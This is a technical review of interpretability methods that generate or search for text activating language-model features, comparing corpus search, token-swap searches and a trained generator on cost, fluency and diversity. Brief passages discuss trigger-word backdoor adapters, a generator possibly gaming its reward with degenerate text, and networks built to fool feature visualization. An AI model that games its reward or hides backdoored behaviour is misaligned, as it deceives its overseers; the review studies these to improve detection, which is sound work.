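De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested the generator on hidden behaviours. They trained small add-ons that make the subject model respond to a trigger word with unrelated words, such as "rage, hate, destroy" for "Norway". Each add-on reads one direction and writes another. When given the written direction, the generator named at least one of the hidden words in 85% of its texts, averaged over 32 add-ons with ordinary trigger words. For the 16 add-ons with the full scan, only 2% of the best corpus passages named one.

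But the generated texts hardly aligned with the direction. The best of 16 texts had an average cosine of 0.066, about the same as the corpus peak for random directions and lower than the 0.088 that corpus search reached. The texts showed what the direction makes the model write, but they did not activate it, so selecting texts by cosine would have been a poor way to find the informative ones.

### Can the generator game the reward?

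Some systems train a model to describe activations and use a second trained model to judge the descriptions. The first model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. De Schamphelaere and colleagues see an advantage in taking the reward directly from the subject model, because anyone can check a text by running that model on it. They acknowledge that the generator could still find degenerate text that scores well, and they have not tested how far training can go before the text deteriorates.

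Token-swap searches have already found such text for many features. After 300 training steps, the metamodel's texts were still about as fluent as ordinary web text, but longer training could change that.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that training made a related system's outputs more repetitive. Their model reconstructs a text from its activation, and they trained it to prefer reconstructions that preserve the gist, details, names and numbers of the original. After four rounds on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, its score on questions about the original text had risen from 0.458 to 0.608, but the share of outputs in which at least half the 4-grams were repeats had risen from 0.6% to 28.4%. With Mistral-Small-24B, that share rose from 0.3% to 55.5%. The scores alone would not have revealed this repetition. Their reward was not an activation, so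 the metamodel may not deteriorate in the same way.

Their training method limits how far the model moves from a reference model, but each round used the previous round's result as the new reference, so the model could drift a little further every time. A KL penalty for the metamodel would need a fixed reference, and the choice of reference would change the target. If the reference were the original language model, the best generator would sample from the tilted distribution for each direction. Using the supervised generator instead would make the target a reweighted version of that generator's output, including any triggers it already tends to produce.

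The original language model is the better reference for studying a feature, but the penalty would have to be weak because the cosine cannot exceed 1. Producing text that activates the rare feature requires a divergence of about 8 nats from the original model. If such text raises the cosine by 0.6, the reward outweighs the penalty only when $\beta$ is above about 13.

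## Activation, fluency and cost compared

Once trained, the metamodel generates a text in about 0.05 seconds, while a token-swap search can take several minutes to produce one prompt. Training the metamodel also takes compute, so whether it saves compute overall depends on how many targets it is used for. A comparison also has to cover how strongly the texts activate the feature and how readable they are.

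### What each method has to compute

The table counts passes through a language model. "Tested" means someone has published how strongly the finished texts activate a neuron, dictionary feature or other internal direction.

| Method | Computation | Gradients | Training in advance | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | 1 pass per corpus token, for all features at once | No | No | Yes |
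| Best-of-n | 1 pass per token for each of n texts, plus a re-read | No | No | As a baseline |
| Prompted writer | As best-of-n | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed steering vector | 1 pass per token, plus a re-read | No | No | No |
| PPLM | 5–12 forward and 3–10 backward passes per token | Yes | No | No |
| FUDGE | 1 pass per token, plus a small predictor on up to 200 candidates | No | Yes | No |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 1 pass per token for each particle | No | Only for a learned lookahead function | No |
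| Beam search | About 225,000 tokens per target | No | No | Yes |
| Token-swap search | Roughly 10,000 to 77,000 candidate texts per target | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy-based sampling | From 160 passes over the whole text to 2,000 forward and backward | In some versions | No | No |
| Trained generator | 1 pass per token, plus a re-read | No | Yes | Yes |

With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Generating one text with PPLM therefore takes as much compute as generating 8 to 22 ordinary texts, or 14 to 42 if the score comes from a clean subject model. One long EPO run, with 76,800 candidates of 12 tokens, takes as much compute as generating 28,800 ordinary texts of 32 tokens. Even the slowest version of PPLM could write almost 700 texts with that compute, so it could fail most of the time and still be competitive.

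However, counting passes understates how long the generators take. A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but it has to generate new tokens in sequence. Based on the times De Schamphelaere and colleagues report, the metamodel generated about 900 tokens a second, while a corpus scan with a model of the same size processed about 12,000. With that difference taken into account, PPLM could write about 50 texts in the time one EPO run takes.

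### Measured running times

| Method | Subject model | Hardware | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO, one run of 300 steps | Pythia-12B | RTX A6000 | About 200 s |
| EPO, three runs of 150 steps | Gemma 2 2B | RTX A6000 | About 470 s |
| ADAPT benchmark, one run | Gemma 2 2B | A40 | About 80 s |
| GCG, 150 steps | Qwen3.6-27B | H200 | 274.5 s |
| EPO, 300 steps | Qwen3.6-27B | H200 | 932.0 s |
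| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | H200 | 6.3 s, averaged over 512 targets |
| Metamodel, 64 texts | Qwen3.6-27B | H200 | 3.35 s, generation only |

The first row comes from Thompson and colleagues and the third from Cardoso and colleagues, whose figure of 80 seconds is for ideal GPU conditions. The second row is calculated from the 1.05 seconds per step that Graham and colleagues measured. In a run of 150 steps, their two variants add little time, about 3% for the diffusion model and about 13% for GPT-4o.

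Only the last four rows share a model and a GPU, and their times need two corrections. First, the metamodel's 3.35 seconds excludes the clean re-read of its 64 texts. These contain about 3,000 tokens, so the re-read would add about a quarter of a second at the speed of the corpus scan. Second, De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated the metamodel's texts in one large batch but ran GCG and EPO on one target at a time. Batching would probably not speed up GCG much, because its 76,800 candidates contain 2.5 million tokens, which would take over 200 seconds to process even at the scan's speed. EPO could be sped up more, since most of its extra time over GCG is spent computing the exact cross-entropy of every candidate.

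The only running times for the untested methods come from attribute control with small models. FUDGE was much faster than PPLM there, and Mix and Match fell in between. That order would probably hold for features, but the times would not apply to a model with 27 billion parameters.

### How many targets repay the training

The 3.35 seconds also excludes training. If training takes $T$ seconds of GPU time, a search takes $c_s$ seconds per target and the trained generator takes $c_g$, then the generator becomes cheaper after

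$$N = \frac{T}{c_s - c_g}$$

targets. De Schamphelaere and colleagues list their training settings but not the training time, so $T$ has to be an assumption. At the measured speed, writing the 4.9 million texts for reinforcement learning would take about 71 H200-hours. The weight updates and the supervised stage would add to that, so a total of a few hundred hours seems plausible. With $c_g = 3.6$ to include the re-read, the results are:

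| Assumed training cost | Targets to repay it against GCG | Against EPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H200-hours | 1,300 | 390 |
| 300 H200-hours | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 H200-hours | 13,300 | 3,900 |

For a dozen features, training a generator therefore doesn't save compute, but it may well make sense to use one that somebody else has released. For a whole dictionary of 131,072 features, however, EPO would need about 34,000 H200-hours and GCG about 10,000, while the metamodel would need about 130 plus the compute to train it.

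Corpus search takes even less time. The 6.3 seconds per target comes from one scan of about 54 minutes that covered 512 targets, and more targets would add almost no time. Even without counting training time, the metamodel would be faster than that scan only for fewer than about 900 targets.

The metamodel is therefore worth its compute only if it finds better text. It does for recorded activations. Extrapolating from the corpus-doubling results suggests that a scan would need about 2.5 billion tokens, or about 230 H200-hours, to match a single generated text. The case is weaker for dictionary features, because eight generated texts beat the 10-million-token scan on only about 30% of them.

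Thompson and colleagues argue that optimizing prompts takes less compute than a scan when only a few features matter, though how few depends on the corpus. If a scan processed tokens at the same rate as their EPO runs, 500 million tokens would take about 30 hours, as long as 540 runs. The 54-minute scan took as long as 12 GCG searches or three to four EPO searches. That scan was slower than necessary because its overlapping windows put each token through the model about four times.

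A researcher who expects to study more targets later can store the activations instead of repeating the scan. However, De Schamphelaere and colleagues calculate that one layer's activations for 320 million tokens would fill 3.3 terabytes, and the files would be useless for any other model or layer.

### How fluent the texts are

Graham and colleagues chose their cross-entropy limits of 3 and 9 to match human writing. These limits kept 90% of EPO's texts, 41% of GCG's, 43% of GPT-4o's and 79% of the corpus passages. GPT-4o normally writes clean sentences, so most of its rejected texts were probably too predictable rather than too strange. Because the filter rejects GPT-4o's texts and real passages more often than EPO's texts, it is a poor guide to what people find readable.

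The window can also change which method wins. Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as EPO's helper on their story-rewriting task. Average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38, and the texts became slightly less effective overall. But when only texts inside the window counted, the smaller helper won 60% of comparisons because more of its texts qualified.

The human ratings closely followed cross-entropy, which supports using cross-entropy as a rough measure of fluency. But the rated sentences came in equal numbers from EPO, its two variants and GPT-4o, so some of the agreement may reflect the large difference between GPT-4o's sentences and EPO's. The ratings are weaker evidence that cross-entropy can rank two similar texts.

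Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty helps people recognize what a feature responds to. Adding penalties to GCG had already lowered its activations. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus passages). The prompts came from plain GCG, GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and ADAPT. The penalty did not significantly change the ratings. For plain GCG, ratings correlated with activation (0.645), and prompts that activated a feature more than any corpus passage did were nearly always interpretable, even though they were gibberish.

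This is good evidence that strong activation matters more than grammar, but the raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top corpus passages next to the prompts. Recognizing a known pattern in gibberish is easier than discovering an unknown one. The fluency penalty may also have been too weak to matter. At weight 1, making a prompt more fluent by 8 nats per token improves its score as much as 8 more units of activation, which is little for the late-layer features that made up most of the sample. ADAPT received the highest ratings, and it does penalize disfluent text, but mainly towards the end of its search.

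The metamodel's results suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated texts for 400 recorded activations and compared them with the passages that had produced those activations. Under Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different family, the generated texts were slightly more probable than the originals, by 0.08 nats per token. A language model also judged which text in each pair was more coherent, with the pair shown in both orders. The generated text won about 17% of the time, tied 50% and lost 33%. These results were better than those for the untrained model's continuations of the original text, but worse than those for corpus passages. Choosing the best of 64 texts raised the average cosine from 0.80 to 0.87 without making the texts less coherent.

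These targets came from ordinary text, which favours fluency, and the paper has no equivalent test for dictionary features.

### Whether to require fluency

Fluent text is useful partly because a person has to read it and pick out the trigger. Graham and colleagues add that fluent text is more likely to occur when people use the model, so it reveals more about the feature's normal role. Sometimes a search can produce more fluent text with little loss in performance. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran both token-swap searches, EPO and GCG, on recorded activations, the centred cosines were almost equal, although EPO's strings had an average cross-entropy of 4.91 and GCG's had 13.22, about the same as random tokens.

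In other cases, requiring fluent text lowers activation a lot. Thompson and colleagues found that, for random directions, EPO's prompts became about as predictable as text from the Pile only after their alignment with the direction fell by three standard deviations. A strict fluency requirement could also exclude the misspellings and odd combinations that corpus search misses, and bring back the correlations of ordinary text.

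The evidence favours optimising for fluency late in the search rather than throughout. One can first search for strong activation, as ADAPT mostly does, and then try to make the result readable. Keeping the whole frontier from EPO helps in a similar way, because a reader can use the fluent prompts to interpret the strongly activating ones. Language models prompted to write the text have little trouble with fluency. He and colleagues, for instance, instruct theirs to write natural, grammatical sentences of 15 to 30 words.

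### Why EPO beats the corpus in one study and loses in another

In ContextBench, EPO activated about 95% of dictionary features more strongly than the corpus passages did. In the metamodel experiments, however, EPO averaged 0.396 on recorded activations across 64 targets, while corpus search averaged 0.572 across 486. On the same 64 targets, EPO scored 0.166 lower than corpus search. The metamodel's best of eight texts scored 0.416 higher than EPO on those targets and 0.421 higher than GCG.

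| | Graham and colleagues | De Schamphelaere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 102 dictionary features | 64 recorded activations |
| Measure | Maximum activation | Centred cosine |
| Subject model | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Start | Three pieces of web text | One string of random tokens |
| Text length | 36 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Search | Three runs of 150 steps, 8 prompts each | One run of 300 steps, 3 prompts |
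| Fluency | Cross-entropy of 3 to 9 | A penalty, but no limit |

The text lengths are too similar to matter. The number of candidates is not an obvious handicap either, since De Schamphelaere and colleagues evaluated 76,500 per target, about as many as a successful run on Pythia-12B used. Cardoso and colleagues evaluated at most an eighth as many on the same subject model as ContextBench, and their token-swap searches often reached lower activations than corpus text. The number of candidates therefore matters, but it can't explain EPO's failure on the recorded activations.

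The target probably matters most, because a recorded activation combines many features. As a toy model, suppose the activation is the sum of 64 equally strong, perpendicular directions, since the SAE for this layer keeps an average of 64 features at each token. A text that shares $j$ of those directions and replaces the rest with others has a cosine of $j/64$. EPO's score would then correspond to sharing about 25 directions, and corpus search's to about 37. Many of the right directions occur together in normal writing, so a real passage already combines them, while a token-swap search has to assemble them one token at a time.

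This explanation has some direct support. De Schamphelaere and colleagues mention an earlier run on dictionary features in which GCG reached higher cosines than the metamodel. They warn that this run isn't comparable with their main results because it used different features and a different version of the metamodel. But it suggests that token swapping can work well in their set-up when the target is a dictionary feature.

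For random directions in Pythia-12B, EPO's lead over the corpus scan disappeared once EPO's prompts had to be fluent. EPO can thus beat a corpus in a fairly large model, and on targets other than dictionary features. But its lead can depend on unnatural text, which is little help in matching an activation that came from a natural passage.

The fluency weights in the metamodel comparison, which ran from 0.1 to 0.37, also put EPO at a disadvantage. At those weights, lowering the cross-entropy from 13 to 5 improved the objective as much as raising the cosine by 0.8 to 3, although a cosine can't exceed 1. The objective therefore strongly favored making the text fluent before matching the target. In the four examples that De Schamphelaere and colleagues print, the strings with the heaviest weight scored only 0.02 to 0.30. The weights can't be the whole explanation, because GCG had no fluency term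 and did no better.

Using a single random start and the raw cosine as the objective may also have hurt the result. ContextBench took the best of three runs. Extra starts might close part of the 0.166 gap, but no experiment measures how much they would help on recorded activations.

ContextBench's setup favored EPO because the fluency window removed a fifth of the corpus passages, possibly including the strongest ones for some features. That could inflate the 95% figure, though probably not enough to reverse the result.

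Model size is the least certain factor, because the two studies tested none of the same models. Running EPO on dictionary features of Qwen3.6-27B, starting from several passages of web text, would show whether the target or the model caused the difference.

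## Why methods return the same few triggers

A method can generate eight fluent texts that all activate a feature strongly but cover only one of the things the feature responds to. This failure is called collapse. It is easy to mistake for a correct result because some features have only one trigger.

### One trigger or many

Cardoso and colleagues point out that a rare, narrow dictionary feature may respond to only one vocabulary token. If it does, a method that keeps returning that token is working properly. A feature can also be narrower than its corpus passages suggest. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports that, of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts modelled on their own examples, and 23 on at most a fifth. If a generator uses the same phrasing every time for such a feature, other phrasings may not activate it.

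Neurons usually seem to have several triggers. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list everything that the passages that most strongly activate a neuron might have in common, then split the list into single conditions and grouped the similar ones. Neurons averaged 2.2 to 2.5 groups in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. These counts are rough, because they depend on the grouping method and the first step deliberately kept every plausible trigger. Running the same procedure on random directions would show how many groups it finds by chance.

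Testing triggers from another source can distinguish collapse from a narrow feature. If a corpus passage contains a different trigger, and a clean re-read confirms that it activates the feature, the method missed it. Finding no other trigger is weaker evidence that the feature is narrow, since both sources may have missed the same triggers.

### How a method loses triggers

One cause is a high strength $\beta$. Suppose a feature activates at 8 on "for example" and 6 on "such as", and the language model writes the two equally often. In the tilted distribution, "for example" is $e^{2\beta}$ times as common as "such as". The weaker trigger makes up 27% of activating texts at $\beta = 0.5$, 12% at $\beta = 1$ and 2% at $\beta = 2$.

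A large batch has the same effect in best-of-n. Suppose "for example" scores higher than "such as", and 1% of the generator's texts contain "for example", 3% contain "such as" and none contain both. With 10 candidates, the winner contains "such as" 24% of the time and "for example" 10% of the time. With 100 candidates, "such as" wins 35% of the time and "for example" 63%. With 1,000, "such as" almost never wins. But a batch of 1,000 contains about 10 texts with "for example" and 30 with "such as", so keeping the best 16 texts rather than one would usually preserve both triggers.

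In reinforcement learning, the reward can make a generator produce the same few texts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame the metamodel's lack of variety on its training objective, which scored each text separately and had no entropy or diversity term. Eight copies of the best text received the same reward as eight different texts that were equally good. The earlier supervised stage may already have limited variety, because it used at most three of the strongest passages for each dictionary feature.

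EPO can lose triggers when it selects which prompts to keep. If one prompt contains a strong trigger early in the search, its descendants can replace the other prompts, because EPO fills every slot from the same pool of children. Cardoso and colleagues attribute EPO's near-duplicates to this population-wide selection.

Thompson and colleagues list 12 prompts on the frontier for neuron 3 in layer 17 of Pythia-12B. Eight of them contain the words "hit on TV, streaming online", and another three are variants of a garbled string about American television channels. The 12 prompts make different trade-offs between activation and fluency, but they give only two or three ideas about what the neuron detects.

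Sequential Monte Carlo can lose triggers when the texts it keeps descend from the same earlier text, and an energy-based sampler can stay near one trigger for a whole run. A prompted language model tends to repeat wording. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 27.9% of pairs of generated texts shared a sequence of at least two tokens, compared with 18.0% of pairs of the feature's own examples. For sequences of at least five tokens, the figures were 4.3% and 3.7%, so the model reused short phrases but rarely long ones.

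### How varied the metamodel's texts are

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared eight texts per feature from several sources. One source was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words so that a second model can reconstruct it from the description. They computed the Vendi scores with two sentence-embedding models to check whether the scores depended on the choice of embedding.

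| Source of the eight texts | Vendi score | Vendi score, second embedding | Specificity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language autoencoder | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.17 | not comparable |
| Metamodel | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.108 |
| Corpus search | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.143 |
| Writer given corpus passages | 3.4 | 5.7 | 0.19 | 0.140 |
| Generator trained on rare features | 4.2 | 7.3 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

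Specificity is how much more alike texts for the same feature are than texts for different features. Coverage is how close the eight texts come to other corpus passages that activate the feature, compared with texts for an unrelated feature. The autoencoder's coverage can't be compared with that of the other methods because it produces descriptions rather than examples.

Scores are higher with the second embedding, but the sources rank in the same order. The sources cover different numbers of features, and the prompted writer covers only 159, but the metamodel scored only 2.3 on those same 159. The generator in the last row scores highest only because its texts have little to do with the feature they were written for.

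The metamodel's texts for a feature repeat a theme more than exact wording. Two texts for a typical feature share about 4% of their three-token runs.

Firing rates also suggest that the metamodel's texts are too alike. With one text per feature, the metamodel does as well as the prompted writer, but with eight the writer succeeds 95% of the time and the metamodel 89%. When the first text fails, the writer's extra texts succeed more often than the metamodel's. However, lack of variety does not explain which features the metamodel fails on, since its texts for those features are slightly more varied than its texts for the rest.

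### Descriptions that are too narrow

To test whether the missing variety matters, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe 512 dictionary features from texts that activate them. The model then used each description to classify 40 unseen corpus passages. Twenty activated the feature, ten had zero activation, and ten fell just below the threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates in the table, and guessing would score 0.5.

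| Texts behind the description | Activating passages accepted | Other passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strongest corpus passages | 71% | 91% | 0.81 |
| 16 strongest of 64 metamodel texts | 38% | 99% | 0.68 |
| 16 of the 64, varied in wording | 40% | 98% | 0.69 |
| 16 of the 64, varied in activations | 40% | 98% | 0.69 |
| 4 autoencoder outputs | 37% | 96% | 0.67 |

Passages that matched the descriptions based on metamodel texts usually activated the feature, but the descriptions missed most of the passages that activate it. In one example, the strongest metamodel text reached an activation of 17.0, above the corpus peak of 15.7. The four strongest metamodel texts all described an analysis identifying known compounds or something similar, while the corpus passages also mentioned disease genes, a drug's target and new genetic variants. The description based on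 metamodel texts scored 0.62. The one based on corpus passages covered scientific findings in general and scored 0.88. The researchers drew this example from features on which the corpus did much better. For the "perpetuate" feature, which they chose as a best case for the metamodel, the metamodel description scored 0.88 and the corpus description scored 0.72.

Choosing texts for variety barely helped. Repeatedly adding the text least like those already chosen raised balanced accuracy by about 0.01, about as much as the corpus descriptions' score changed when they were retested on a new set of passages. Variety may have helped so little because all 64 texts show the same kind of trigger, in which case no selection from them could show the others. The experiment did not test this explanation.

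The comparison also favoured corpus search, because the test passages came from a corpus and the corpus examples contained nearly twice as much text as the metamodel's. Nobody ran the reverse test of using the descriptions to recognize generated texts. The 38% is therefore good evidence that the descriptions were too narrow for ordinary text, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from low diversity.

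The metamodel's texts also missed some of the ways to activate the feature strongly, not just weakly. The researchers divided the activating passages into four bands by strength. Descriptions based on metamodel texts matched 27 percentage points fewer of the passages than corpus descriptions did in the weakest band, 37 and 34 points fewer in the two middle bands, and 29 points fewer in the strongest.

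### Why the strongest triggers can mislead

Finding every strong trigger would still not be enough to describe a feature, because most activations are weaker and may have other causes, as they do for the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B.

Bolukbasi and colleagues investigated why the top sentences for BERT neurons formed a different pattern in each dataset. They found that each dataset occupied its own region of BERT's embedding space, and that nearby sentences tended to be alike. The ten strongest sentences in any direction could therefore come from one neighbourhood and share a theme that had little to do with the direction. If a search stays near the first activating text it finds, the texts it generates could also share a theme that has little to do with the neuron or feature.

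Unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the changing patterns remained after the researchers removed these outliers, so outliers were not the main cause.

In the same study, Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each neuron's activations, not just the strongest, into five bands and counted how often common words appeared in each. In 1.9% of neuron–word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in one dataset, and far fewer in all four. Some directions therefore do have a consistent meaning, but it can be hard to see in the ten sentences that activate them most strongly. The researchers recommend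 testing an interpretation on several datasets.

The evidence from image models is more troubling because it concerns generated inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network in which one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximization on that unit produces an image of a doughnut. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image and switches the unit's behaviour to match. After they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They altered another network so that activation maximization produced nearly the same image for all 512 units of a layer. This method needed no classifier, because the optimized images activated the units much more strongly than any photograph did.

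They then tested an unaltered network. For each class, such as cats, they compared how photographs and optimized images activated the earlier layers. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations from an optimized cat image were about as similar to those from photographs of other things as to those from photographs of cats. They became more similar to those from cat photographs only in later layers. The optimized image therefore produced a high output from the cat unit through different intermediate activations than photographs of cats did.

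Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows only where a function is highest and lowest, and its values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ there. Guessing the midpoint everywhere guarantees an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better prediction if the function may be any neural network. For instance, two features might have the same strongest text, "for example", with an activation of 10, and the same weakest text, a blank line, with an activation of 0, but one of them might also reach 9 on every question.

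One reply is that this worst-case result does not show that real features are usually so deceptive. It also assumes that the researcher sees only the two extremes, and texts with measured activations at many levels provide more information. Geirhos and colleagues also say that deliberate manipulation may rarely be plausible and that feature visualization is useful. They recommend using it to explore ideas rather than confirm them, and always together with dataset examples, although those can be manipulated too.

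Another reply is that the optimized images started from noise and remained easy to tell apart from photographs. Fluent generated text may be much closer to ordinary input than gibberish from a token-swap search is. One could check this by comparing how generated texts and corpus passages for the same feature activate the subject model's earlier layers, with passages for other features as the baseline. No published study appears to have done this for text. Failing the check would be a reason to doubt an interpretation, though passing would not prove it right.

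### Independent starts and separate groups

The simplest remedy for collapse is to run the search several times. Thompson and colleagues found that EPO got stuck in very different places from different random starts, which gave some variety without changing the method. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a particular trigger, three runs have a 14% chance and 60 runs have a 95% chance. Sixty of Thompson and colleagues' runs would take over three hours for a single neuron.

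ADAPT's separate groups serve the same purpose within one run. Each group had reserved places, and Cardoso and colleagues gave additional places to the candidates that had improved most on their own group's previous best. A weaker group could therefore earn extra places, but no group could take more than twice its share of them. The researchers tested ADAPT on dictionary features and judged it by activation and human ratings. The results do not show how many distinct triggers the groups found, or how much the groups contributed to ADAPT's success.

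Neither remedy would help the metamodel much. Its texts for a feature are already independent samples, and they are similar because the generator tends to produce certain themes.

### Banning words and aiming for moderate activation

Another remedy is to ban each trigger the search finds and then search again. Thompson and colleagues used a ban when they optimized prompts to make the model predict a chosen next word. Without the ban, the search often repeated that word. With "dog" banned, the prompts contained "canine" and the French word "animaux" instead. They used the ban only for predicted words, and no published experiment appears to have tried it on a neuron or dictionary feature.

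A ban would also help show whether a feature has more than one trigger. If the activation stays high without the banned word, something else must be causing it. But a search barred from using "example" may return "exmaple", so the ban has to cover variants. A ban is also hard to apply to a feature that responds to a topic, because there may be no particular word to ban.

To find weaker triggers, one can aim at a chosen activation $c$ instead of the maximum:

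$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\beta (f(x) - c)^2}$$

In the toy example with texts A to D, setting $c = 5$ and $\beta = 1$ returns text C more than 99% of the time. Maximizing log probability plus activation does not return C at any strength. Repeating the search at several values of $c$ would give texts across the feature's range, much as researchers sample corpus passages at different activation levels. Thompson and colleagues suggest searching for less strongly activating prompts as future work. A target band does not ensure variety within it, and very low activations may reflect interference from overlapping features.

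### Penalizing similarity and rewarding variety

*Feature Visualization* reduced repetition in images by optimizing several images together and penalizing them for being alike. A version for $k$ texts would maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \gamma \sum_{i<j} s(x_i, x_j)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two texts and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty. Thompson and colleagues mention this as a possible extension but did not test it.

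The choice of $s$ matters because, as with the Vendi score, comparing whole texts would let the search change the subject and keep the same trigger. Comparing only the words around the activating token would make this harder. Thompson and colleagues would also like to find texts that activate the feature through different parts of the model, which would require measuring how earlier neurons and attention heads contribute to the activation.

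In the closest test on features, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to pick varied texts from the metamodel's output. That attempt failed, but a similarity penalty might still work, because applying it during the search can lead to texts that the metamodel would not have written.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can favour variety, as in Sinha and colleagues' correction for common outcomes. Suppose eight texts each have an activation of 8, six of them on "oboe" and two on "lute". Dividing each activation by the number of texts that share its word gives each "oboe" text a reward of about 1.3 and each "lute" text a reward of 4. Sinha and colleagues did not test their method on features, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues only suggest adding a diversity objective to their own method.

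A diversity reward should count only texts that activate the feature. Otherwise the generator can earn it with unrelated text, and its output may come to resemble that of the generator trained on rare features. An ordinary entropy bonus also makes gibberish as likely as fluent text with the same activation. With a weight of $1/\beta$ on the bonus, the best generator writes each text $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta f(x)}$, without the factor $p(x)$, the text's probability under the language model. A KL penalty towards the language model restores that factor.

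GFlowNet training aims for variety more directly, by teaching a generator to write each text in proportion to its reward. Hu, Jain and colleagues applied it to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023), on tasks such as filling a gap in a story. To aim it at a feature, one could set the reward to $p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$ and minimize

$$\left(\log Z_\theta + \log \pi_\theta(x) - \log p(x) - \beta f(x)\right)^2$$

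Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator, and $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of the constant $Z$. The loss is zero for every text only when the generator matches the tilted distribution.

If the generator trains only on its own texts, the average update points in the same direction as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so it can miss the same triggers. The advantage is that the loss also works on texts from other sources. Suppose a corpus passage contains a trigger that the generator almost never writes, and the passage is 1,000 times as probable under the tilted distribution as under the generator. If $Z_\theta$ is accurate, the passage's loss is $(\ln 1000)^2 \approx 48$, and training makes the passage more likely. No published experiment appears to have used GFlowNet training on a neuron or dictionary feature. The first step would be to collect varied triggers from corpus search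 and repeated token-swap runs, since the generator is unlikely to discover rare ones by itself.
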